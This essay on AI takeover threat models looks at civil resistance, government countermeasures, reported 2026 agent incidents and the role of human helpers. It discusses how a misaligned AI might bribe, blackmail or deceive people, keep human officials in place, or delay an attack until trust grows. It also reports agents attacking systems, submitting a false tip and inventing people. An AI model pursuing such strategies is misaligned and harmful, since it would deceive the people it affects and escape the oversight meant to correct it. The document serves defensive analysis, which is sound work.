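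In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns attracted more people, and soldiers and officials were more likely to defect to them.

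Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed after at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. Activists have since treated this as a target, but Chenoweth warned against doing so in a 2020 paper on the "3.5% rule". The figure describes past campaigns and doesn't guarantee that future ones will succeed. It counts only people at the largest event. Those campaigns may have had far more supporters who stayed at home, so an organiser who gathered 3.5% without that wider support might fail. Most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached 3.5%. The rule also has two exceptions. About 6% of the population took part in campaigns in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011, but the monarchy survived in both countries.

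Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth found that only about a third of those since 2010 had won. One likely reason is that recent movements have relied on street demonstrations and made less use of strikes, which hurt a government more. Demonstrations put pressure on rulers who care what people think or fear that their soldiers might change sides, and an AI might do neither.

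### Collaboration under occupation

Research on occupied countries shows that people seldom withdraw their cooperation. The historian Robert Paxton estimated that about 2% of French adults were active in the Resistance during the Second World War. Others consider his definition too narrow because it leaves out many people who hid fugitives or passed on information. But most people kept working, and the Germans governed through the existing French administration. In July 1942, French police officers, taking orders from the same superiors as before, arrested about 13,000 Jews in and around Paris.

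A misaligned AI could face less resistance if it left human officials in place. In a 2014 study, Jeremy Ferwerda and Nicholas Miller compared French towns on either side of the line between the zone under direct German rule and the zone governed by the French regime at Vichy. They found less resistance on the Vichy side and concluded that people resist less when their own countrymen govern them. Matthew Kocher and Nuno Monteiro replied that the Germans had drawn the line to keep important railways on their own side. The resistance sabotaged railways, so this could explain the difference. Ferwerda and Miller's conclusion remains plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it.

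People's loyalties also predict their behaviour less well than one might expect. Stathis Kalyvas argues in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that civilians tend to cooperate with whichever side controls their area, whatever they thought of it beforehand, because that side can protect and punish them. Kocher, Monteiro and Adria Lawrence found that many French nationalists, who might have seemed the most likely to resist a foreign army, collaborated with one because they saw the French left as the more dangerous enemy. Someone who hates the idea of AI rule might similarly accept an AI's help against a rival party or country.

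### A ruler that needs few workers

La Boétie argued that a tyrant falls if people stop serving him, because he can do little alone. But an AI could build its own workforce. If copies of it did the planning and robots did the work, people could withdraw their labour without depriving it of anything.

The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung described a human version of this problem. Nonviolence works poorly when rulers don't depend on the people they oppress, so the oppressed need a chain of intermediaries who can reach someone the rulers do need. Under an AI, that chain would end with the engineers who maintain chip factories and power stations. Suppose an AI needs 100 million workers at first and 50,000 ten years later. At first, a strike by one in ten of them would deprive it of 10 million workers. Ten years later, a strike by everyone outside the 50,000 would not affect it, but a strike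 by 5,000 of the right engineers could still do serious damage.

The AI would choose its engineers carefully and pay them well. La Boétie described a similar arrangement under tyranny, in which five or six people have the tyrant's ear, several hundred profit under them, and several thousand profit under those, so many people have a stake in his rule. With only 50,000 workers to satisfy, an AI could afford to be extremely generous to each.

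Robot soldiers wouldn't desert the AI. Someone might still be able to hack them or change their instructions, but that takes a few experts, and a large movement would help little.

The theory therefore applies best to the early stages of a takeover, when people have the most power to refuse. But they would also have the least reason to, because the AI would still be useful and its intentions unclear. By the time most people wanted to strike, the AI might no longer need them. If robots improved slowly and the AI depended on human labour for, say, twenty years, people would have much longer to work out what was wrong.

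### Could a government fight back?

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises that tested how officials might respond to a crisis. The players, who included current and former officials, acted as members of America's National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

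The players' first disagreement was about whom to blame. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to mobilise against China, particularly around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. Doing both would be very difficult. They found some measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications.

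The players also doubted that the government could shut down the affected machines. It would need help from the companies that made them, some of them foreign, and it had no detailed plan. Smith and colleagues ran two-hour discussions, so the exercises are better evidence of how officials reason than of what they would do. The players' task was easier in one respect, because they learned in the second round that AI agents were responsible. A real government might take much longer to find out, and an AI could gain a lot by making the attack look Chinese.

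The options get worse if an AI has already spread worldwide and can survive without human maintenance. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three that America might attempt alone. First, America could explode nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take roughly 150 explosions, ordinary buildings would shield many machines, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. Second, it could try to shut down the internet, but traffic can take many alternative routes and people need the services the internet carries. Third, it could release another AI to hunt the first, but the second AI might fail or get out of control itself.

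Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, so his conclusion applies to the last stage of a takeover and has little bearing on an AI still on its developer's servers.

Gruetzemacher (2026) is more hopeful in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. He distinguishes cases in which people could regain control, but with extreme losses, from those in which they couldn't regain it, and argues that preparation can move a case from the second group to the first. An AI operating worldwide needs data centres, networks, power, factories and robots, which people may be able to disable without outwitting the AI. In the worst cases, that would mean shutting down power grids that hospitals and food supplies also depend on. Leaders would be more willing to order this if they knew that most people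 would survive, so stocks of food and medicine could make resistance both more likely and less deadly. An AI that knew about these stocks might also be less willing to attempt a takeover.

Gruetzemacher recommends guarding against unintended loss of control with automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. These could work well if thousands of trading or logistics systems suddenly went out of control together. They seem less useful against gradual disempowerment, which he puts in the same category, because a slow loss of influence has no sudden crash to trigger them.

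Safeguards could also give people time to organise. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even a superintelligence has to obey the laws of physics and mathematics. A system built around those limits could force it to work more slowly or to rely on persuading people, who might refuse and report it. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* notes that such safeguards, if they worked, would also stop a superintelligence that was obeying a criminal or a hostile government.

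### How institutions responded in 2026

The incidents of 2026 were a mild test of whether people would resist, because the AI systems involved weren't known to be seeking power over society and did limited damage. But the incidents gave companies and governments clear warnings, and some responses came much faster than others.

OpenAI could act fastest because it owned the machines. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, it paused some training for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It announced these measures on 18 August. Its new monitoring tools are supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Staff must then pause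 the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule usefully reverses the minister's problem, because doubt leads staff to stop the run instead of delaying a shutdown.

A second pause came in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI had halted training of its latest models until it had better safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says training resumed on 1 October after 11 days. If so, the pause began nearly a week before Condon's report of 26 September. The two pauses are good evidence that a company can stop valuable work when its own systems alarm it, but much weaker evidence that it would stop for a year, or while a rival was about to overtake it.

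Other companies didn't join in. Anthropic said its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). All the leading companies signed a letter about "pacing" AI development, a milder word than stopping, and both OpenAI and Anthropic carried on. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but outsiders couldn't easily check.

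Governments were no more united. Condon reports that President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers. Trump then said that America would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. Commercial and national rivalry had already set these people against one another, so no AI needed to do so.

Courts and legislatures moved more slowly. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). A lawsuit can make companies more careful, but it may take years and can't stop an attack in progress. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and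 pause advanced development. Reason criticised the bill in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), and by early December it had not become law. The bill suggests that some politicians would support drastic action, though they were probably far from a majority, given its lack of progress.

An AI company can also take a long time to notice what its own model has done. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The tip did little harm because the police system had marked it as spam. But Claude hadn't been trying to hide it, and an AI that did try might go undetected for much longer.

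## Does human help make up for missing AI capability, and does it bring the danger forward?

An AI attempting a takeover has to get past everyone who might stop it. It needs less ability of its own if people do part of its work or fail to stop it when they could. This is the substitution claim, which most scenarios assume without stating.

The follow-up to the 2021 comparison of seven takeover scenarios argues that, roughly, the weaker the competitive pressures and the more competently people make the crucial decisions, the more capable the AIs have to be for disaster to occur. AIs need far less capability in Critch's and Christiano's stories of delegation than in the classic story of a sudden superintelligence, where the AI must gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead in power large enough to overcome all opposition) from almost nothing.

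This pattern isn't independent evidence for the claim, because a writer who makes the AI weak has to give it human help for a takeover to happen.

Karnofsky uses the claim to answer the common objection that AIs can't be dangerous without bodies. On Cold Takes, he replies that they could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money through research and trading. He also imagines a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, even though they would have no physical presence on Earth.

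The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks a bodiless enemy must be harmless. But it assumes enough people on Earth would do what the aliens asked, which a sceptic might doubt.

### How many months is help worth?

Suppose an AI's ability doubles every *d* months, and human help lowers the ability needed for a takeover, *T*, by a factor *f*. Without help, an AI with ability *A* reaches *T* after *d* × log₂(*T*/*A*) months, where log₂ counts the doublings it needs. With help, it only has to reach *T*/*f*, so it gets there *d* × log₂(*f*) months sooner. This head start doesn't depend on *T*, so it can be calculated from *d* and *f* even though nobody knows *T*.

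If *f* is 8 and *d* is 6, help saves three doublings, or 18 months. These numbers are illustrative, and the table gives the head start for other values.

| Help lowers the required ability by a factor of | Ability doubles every 7 months | Every 6 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 months | 6 months | 3.6 months |
| 8 | 21 months | 18 months | 10.8 months |
| 64 | 42 months | 36 months | 21.6 months |

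Even a great deal of human help brings the danger forward by a fairly modest amount of time, because each further doubling of *f* adds only *d* months. Help also makes less difference to the timing when AI improves faster, since the AI soon has the missing ability itself.

The best-known estimate of *d* comes from METR, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. METR previously estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months, according to *metr time horizons now 10x year*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a later figure of about 129 days for models since 2023, with a plausible range of 104 to 158 days.

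*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updates METR's measurements and reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that doubling rate, human help that lowers the threshold eightfold brings the danger forward by about 11 months.

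The doubling time seems fairly solid for the kind of task METR uses. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A takeover would be very different from METR's original tasks, though. Those mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. Progress looks slower on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew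 much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Organising people and outwitting opponents is messy work too, so the right *d* for a takeover may be longer than 3.6 months, which would make human help more valuable.

Other evidence suggests that *d* could shrink. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI had probably helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimated speed-up varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argues that such a speed-up could compound, and that a naive extrapolation would predict superintelligence within a year. In that case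 human help would hardly change the date, since an eightfold reduction in the threshold would save less than six months if *d* fell to 1.8 months.

The value of *f* is much harder to estimate. Nobody has observed a takeover with or without help, and there is no proper scale for comparing the two. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. In METR's data, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. "Eight times less able" may therefore mean different things at different points on the scale.

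Researchers could measure something like *f* for harmless projects. They might ask a series of models to open a small shop, with and without a budget for hiring people, and see how much weaker a model could be and still succeed when it had staff. The result would be better than a guess, but it wouldn't fully apply to a takeover, in which the staff might object to the project and other people would be trying to stop it.

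### When the formula misleads

The formula treats ability as a single quantity, but a real plan would probably need several abilities, and the AI would have to wait for the last of them. Suppose AIs become good enough at hacking in 2027 and at planning in 2028, but robots can't run a power station until 2036. An AI working alone would have to wait until 2036. If people ran the power station for it, it could be ready in 2028, eight years sooner. Help with the hacking would save no time. Karnofsky's answer about bodies is strong because people could do the physical work that the AI would otherwise have to wait longest to do itself.

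The formula also assumes a fixed threshold, but defenders will have better AI every year, which raises it. If the ability an AI needs doubles every 12 months and its own ability doubles every 6, the AI gains only one doubling a year on its opponents. The same eightfold help then brings the danger forward by 36 months instead of 18. If defenders kept pace exactly, an AI that was too weak today would never catch up by itself, and human help might decide whether a takeover happened at all.

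An AI also might not act as soon as it could succeed. One online essay on the incentives of power-seeking AI argues that an AI that isn't sure of winning has to weigh the consequences of failure against what it could get by behaving well. Suppose it values victory at 100, failure at 0 and good behaviour at 40. It will rebel only if its chance of winning is above 40%. If human helpers raise that chance from 30% to 50%, it has a reason to try now.

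But human help could also give an AI a reason to wait. If a takeover attempt has a 50% chance of success now, and another year of growing trust would raise that to 80% with a 10% risk of being caught before then, waiting gives the AI a 72% chance overall. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* waits for roughly this reason. Human help can therefore make a takeover possible sooner but delay the open attempt, and people might think things are going well in the meantime.

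### The conquistadors and their allies

The follow-up to the 2021 comparison contrasts two intuitions about how much power a takeover requires. One is that an AI would need a large share of the world's wealth, weapons or computing power, because everyone else would oppose it. The other, drawn from history, is that a takeover can start from very little power. In 1920 Hitler controlled a tiny fraction of the world's resources, and twenty years later he ruled much of Europe. He gained that power because millions of people put their abilities at his disposal, not because he had become thousands of times more able himself.

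Kokotajlo makes the historical argument at length in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. On the way to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, he gained allies who resented Aztec rule. He took the emperor hostage, but in 1520 the Spaniards had to fight their way out of the city with heavy losses. They recovered in Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state that joined them against the Aztecs. When they returned to attack Tenochtitlan in May 1521, their army had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so it was roughly 99% local.

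Francisco Pizarro began with even fewer men, 168 soldiers. In 1532 he invited the Inca emperor to a meeting and captured him. He gave orders through the emperor for months, then killed him, allied with some of the Inca generals and ruled through a puppet emperor. In the Indian Ocean, Afonso de Albuquerque seized several ports for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did, and local allies were crucial to his success.

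Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might need only somewhat better technology and diplomacy than its opponents to take over, rather than miraculous technology. He suggests imagining a war between two groups of people, only one of which has AI advisers. In his scenario, that group wins, but the advisers are in charge by the end.

Kokotajlo also asks what would have happened if Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home. He doubts they would have conquered Mexico, so he thinks the Spaniards' cunning and experience mattered as well as their weapons. If he is right, the precedent only partly supports the claim that human help can make up for missing AI capability. Local allies replaced the soldiers Cortés lacked, but they couldn't replace his skill at winning allies, which he needed from the start.

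Matthew Barnett objected in a comment that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox killed enormous numbers of Aztecs and Incas, including an Inca emperor whose sons then fought a civil war. In Africa, where people were immune to Old World diseases, Europeans conquered little until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos. He withdrew the concession after reading three long history books, and said in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall view hadn't changed. His best counterexample is Afonso, who succeeded without a plague. But Afonso captured ports rather than empires, so his case is weaker evidence about total conquest.

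The examples are also all successes. Kokotajlo denies choosing them selectively, arguing that the conquistadors took the two largest empires in the Americas. But some expeditions were disasters. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, later led an expedition to Florida. About 300 of his men marched inland in 1528, and four survived.

Historians have questioned whether Cortés was using his native allies or they were using him. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall rejects the idea that a few exceptional Spaniards conquered the Americas, and emphasises disease, divisions among the native peoples and steel weapons. The allies had their own aims. Tlaxcala had been at war with the Aztecs for decades. In Texcoco, another important city, a prince named Ixtlilxochitl had fought his brother over the throne before the Spaniards arrived, and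 he backed the Spaniards partly to improve his own position. Such allies may have seen Cortés's company as a small band of useful mercenaries.

We know less about the native allies' plans than about Cortés's, because Spaniards wrote most of the early accounts. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that these writers presented the conquest as a just war and the native population as childlike. They probably gave the allies too little credit for thinking ahead.

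The allies defeated their old enemies, but many allies lost their independence afterwards. The Spaniards broke treaties and took control of the whole region, though Tlaxcala kept some privileges for centuries. In Peru, the Huanca used knotted cords to record the food, porters and soldiers they had given the Spaniards, and their lords later presented these records to a Spanish court in the hope of a reward.

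Allies therefore need not be foolish or devoted to the invader for the precedent to apply. A government that accepts an AI's help against a rival might understand its immediate situation well but wrongly assume that the AI will stay as weak as it was when they made the bargain. The Tlaxcalans could reasonably think they would always outnumber the Spaniards, but more ships kept coming and epidemics kept killing Tlaxcalans. An AI could change the balance much faster by copying itself.

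Unlike people in Mexico in 1519, however, a modern government can learn from what happened to Tlaxcala. An AI would also have to earn its allies' trust through a screen, whereas Cortés could meet his in person, fight beside them and marry his officers into their families.

### What helpers can't supply

An AI that is too weak to carry out a plan may also be too weak to organise the people who could carry it out. A manager with 10,000 new employees would have to decide what each of them should do, in what order, and whom to ask when something went wrong. An AI would have an advantage over a human manager because it could assign every helper a copy of itself that was always available to answer questions. But the copies would still have to notice when a helper was lying, lazy or about to quit.

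Helpers also leak information, change sides and disobey. Some of the cities that joined Cortés later abandoned him. An AI that relies on people therefore needs more skill at choosing them and keeping secrets. The factor *f* accounts for these drawbacks, so it could be less than 1 if the helpers are badly chosen.

Human helpers can't supply some of the abilities an AI lacks. If a plan depends on a scientific discovery that nobody has made, people can build the equipment, but the AI has to make the discovery. If it depends on breaking into a thousand networks before anyone reacts, people are too slow to help. The takeover by a superintelligence that Bostrom describes requires such abilities, so ordinary human help would hardly lower the level of capability the AI needs. Help would lower it much more for a plan to gather money, property and influence over several years.

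An AI could borrow human judgment, but only from a willing ally. A deceived helper couldn't supply it, because someone who helps an AI choose its strategy has to know what the strategy is for. If the ally made most of the important decisions and could still dismiss the AI, the result would be a human takeover with an AI assistant.

### Does needing help make a takeover less likely?

A takeover scenario with more steps has more ways to fail. But a step in which humans help the AI can also make another step easier, so the overall effect on the scenario's likelihood depends on both.

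Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of becoming capable enough to take over by itself within some period. Taking over with a particular technician's help requires less capability, and the AI has a 50% chance of reaching that level. If a bribe has a 30% chance of securing the technician's help, the plan has a 15% chance of success (50% × 30%), which is better than acting alone even though it adds a step. If the bribe had only a 10% chance of working, the plan would have a 5% chance of success, and the AI would do better alone.

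Now suppose the AI needs only one of four kinds of help. It could bribe the technician, trick his manager, threaten a supplier or find a sympathiser. If each has a 30% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, and the plan has a 38% chance of success. If the AI needed all four, the plan's chance of success would fall to about 0.4%.

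| What the plan requires | Chance the AI is able enough | Chance it gets the help | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 10% | Not needed | 10% |
| One particular helper | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Any one of four helpers | 50% | 76% | 38% |
| All four helpers | 50% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

These numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence favours the AI. If a well-run company has trained all its staff and suppliers to report odd requests, the four attempts might well fail together. In the extreme case, where they always succeed or fail together, four options are no better than one, and the plan has a 15% chance of working. The true chance would usually lie between 15% and 38%.

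A scenario that needs a particular person to make a particular mistake therefore deserves more suspicion than one in which many different people could provide the same help. By this test, the 6–4 committee vote in *AI 2027* looks less plausible than the headquarters in Karnofsky's scenario, since thousands of people could rent a building.

Vivid detail can hide this difference. A story about a bribed technician may feel more believable than the bare statement that an AI takes over, but it can't be more probable, because it describes only one of the ways a takeover could happen.

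### What would today's AI need people for?

AI can already do a lot of work that requires only a computer. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, although the model still fell short on most projects.

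The index covers only remote work, so a model could score 100% without being able to do a physical task such as changing a fuse. Freelance clients also want the project to succeed, whereas a takeover's opponents would try to make it fail. The score is therefore good evidence that AI could soon earn money and do office work for itself, but poor evidence about whether it could seize or defend anything.

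Judgment remains another weakness. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year ago were clearly below it.

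If current systems tried to take over, they would probably need people for physical work, access to guarded places, and some of the strategy. Physical work is by far the easiest of these to get from people who don't know its purpose, and an AI with money could pay for it. An AI may also need this kind of help the longest, because software that writes better plans can spread in a day, but every robot has to be built, at first often by people.

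## Which defences matter under each assumption?

If an AI needs people's help to take over, anything that keeps them from helping is a defence. The right defence depends on why they would help. A company that misjudges the reason may train its staff to spot lies when the real problem is that they can't work without the AI.

| Form of help | What would make the helper stop | Defences |
|---|---|---|
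| Deceived | The truth | Disclosure that an AI is involved, independent checks of requests |
| Delegating | A workable alternative, and rivals who stop too | Limits on what people may hand over, practice at working without AI |
| Paid | Losing the job or the payment | Identity and payment checks on hiring platforms |
| Coerced | Protection from the threat | Safe ways to report threats, support for targets |
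| Attached | A weaker bond, or confidence that the AI will come to no harm | Careful design of companion products, credible welfare policies |
| Allied | Lack of opportunity | Insider-risk programmes, agreements between states |

### Labels and second opinions

Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required chatbots and AI agents to tell people that they are not dealing with a person. Companies that break the transparency rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026). Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), an agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. A developer that can't predict whether an agent will meet people should design the agent to identify itself whenever a meeting is reasonably likely.

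A misaligned AI that lies about its goals could also lie about being an AI, as the Mythos 5 agent did when it invented several people. A duty to disclose this would then help only if the developer had built the disclosure into something the AI couldn't alter. People might also come to assume that anyone without a label is human.

Even an honest AI label does little to protect people from persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved people 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent label saying that it was an AI. Nearly everyone in both groups knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar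 result for written messages, in an experiment with 1,601 Americans.

A third group saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for the policy and hide that it was doing so. In this group the effect fell to 6.3 points. This is a large improvement, though Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which people are easy to persuade, and the warning might work less well once people had seen it many times.

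Disclosing a chatbot's intent would work well against a political campaign, which knows what it told the chatbot to do, but badly against a misaligned AI, because the developer doesn't know the AI's real aim and would honestly disclose the wrong one. A company could instead warn its staff that any AI might be trying to mislead them, but such a vague warning may have much less effect than a specific one.

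Independent checks don't require anyone to know what the AI wants. The Boston Police Department's *BPD Community Alert*, which passes on an FBI warning about messages impersonating officials, advises people to verify identities independently and to agree on a family "safe word". Similarly, an engineer who gets a strange request from a colleague can ring him on a number she already has, without having to find anything wrong with the message itself.

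Training people to notice deception is less reliable. Researchers sent ten fake phishing campaigns (emails that try to trick people into clicking a link or revealing a password) to over 19,500 hospital staff. Those who had recently taken the annual security course were no less likely to fall for them, according to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*. HR Reporter's *Cybersecurity training fails to stop phishing* reports that employees who completed interactive lessons fell for the emails 19% less often, but very few completed them, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

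*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is more encouraging. It describes a year of simulated phishing emails with immediate feedback, which it credits with cutting susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months. The share of staff who fell for the emails dropped from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, when many were on holiday, and then settled at about 4.2%. New employees made up less than a tenth of the workforce but about a quarter of the victims. Constant practice probably helps, but if 4% of people still fall for a crude email, an AI that can try a hundred employees will probably fool a few.

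An AI company could also monitor its own models. Dassanayake and colleagues propose watching conversations between AI and staff for signs of manipulation, controlling how the AI's information reaches people, and helping staff resist manipulation. They admit that manipulation may look just like helpful advice. Monitoring also reduces employees' privacy, and they may respond by using a private chatbot that nobody monitors.

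### Keeping the ability to say no

People who delegate to AI need limits on what they may hand over, because they aren't making a mistake that a warning could correct. Some limits already exist. Since 2018, European data protection law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out the mistake that starts the plot of *Colossus*, but the statement isn't a treaty, and neither country can easily inspect the other's command system.

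A legal right to a human decision offers little protection if the human no longer has the skill to make it. In a 2025 study of Polish endoscopy centres, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so other changes may explain some of the fall, but it suggests that even experienced people can lose a skill within months.

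The remedy is to keep practising the skill. The US Naval Academy, which had stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, started again in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. An insurer could similarly have people settle some claims without AI. Suppose it handles a million claims a year, and each costs £1 to settle by AI or £30 by a person. Having twenty people settle 1,000 claims each would add £580,000 a year to its costs. That is a low price for not losing the skill altogether, but a rival could avoid it by skipping the practice, so the practice would probably need an industry-wide rule.

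### Finding out who is hiring

A hiring platform can check who is paying, much as banks check their customers, and show workers the result. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that AI agents could carry verifiable electronic credentials in a digital wallet to prove their identity and what they are authorised to do. A worker might then see that his client was an AI acting for a particular company. RentAHuman, by contrast, labelled almost every client as human and, as Mehta and Deshkumar found, lacked even simple screening of job postings.

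These checks establish who a customer is but not what the customer plans to do. An AI that controls its user's account would pass, and so would a human ally who rents a warehouse in his own name. If the AI splits a project into harmless jobs on five platforms, no platform would see the whole project. Bad customers can also move elsewhere, and Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research showing that anonymous online markets reliably come back after the police close them.

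A simpler check would be to require the user's approval whenever their agent hires someone. On ordinary platforms the agent needs the user's card or login, as Krook notes, so a bank or platform could message the user before the hire goes through. This wouldn't stop a criminal user, but it could expose an agent that was hiring people without its user's knowledge. The messages would inconvenience users, and those who get fifty a day will start approving them without reading them.

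### Making it safe to report a threat

In the earlier example of the blackmailed engineer, obeying was the better choice because exposure would harm her as much as losing £100,000. If support from her employer reduced that harm to the equivalent of £40,000 and nothing else changed, refusing would cost her £32,000 on average and obeying £38,000. She would do better to refuse, even though the AI could still carry out its threat.

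An employer could provide this support by promising to forgive minor misconduct that comes out in a report, paying for a lawyer, and immediately cutting off the AI's access to the employee's messages. It couldn't promise to forgive everything, so an employee whose secret is a serious crime would still have a strong reason to obey the AI.

The law mostly protects people who report dangers, not people who are hiding something. *California SB 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and tell its board about reports every quarter, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Employees can also report to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, and can sue if the company retaliates.

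The protection has large gaps. It doesn't cover contractors, who often do safety testing. If no law has been broken, only employees responsible for managing serious safety incidents are protected for reporting a catastrophic risk. That risk must involve a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An AI's attempt to blackmail one engineer might not qualify unless she could connect it to a much larger danger. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is small for a company with over $500 million in revenue, though a lawsuit could cost it more.

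### Fondness and conscience

Under the European Commission's guidelines, one notice is usually enough, but AI companions will probably need to remind users repeatedly that they are not human. These reminders may do little to weaken the bond, because someone who loves an AI companion usually knows already that it is an AI. In the experiment with the persuasive chatbot, the AI label also had no meaningful effect on how warmly people felt towards it, though they had only one short conversation with it.

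Changes to the product would probably work better. A company could train its companions not to beg users to save them. It could also avoid presenting one version as a unique person, and give plenty of notice before retiring it. OpenAI found it much easier to withdraw GPT-4o when it had a replacement that users liked. But a colder companion may lose customers to a warmer one, and lonely people may lose some real comfort.

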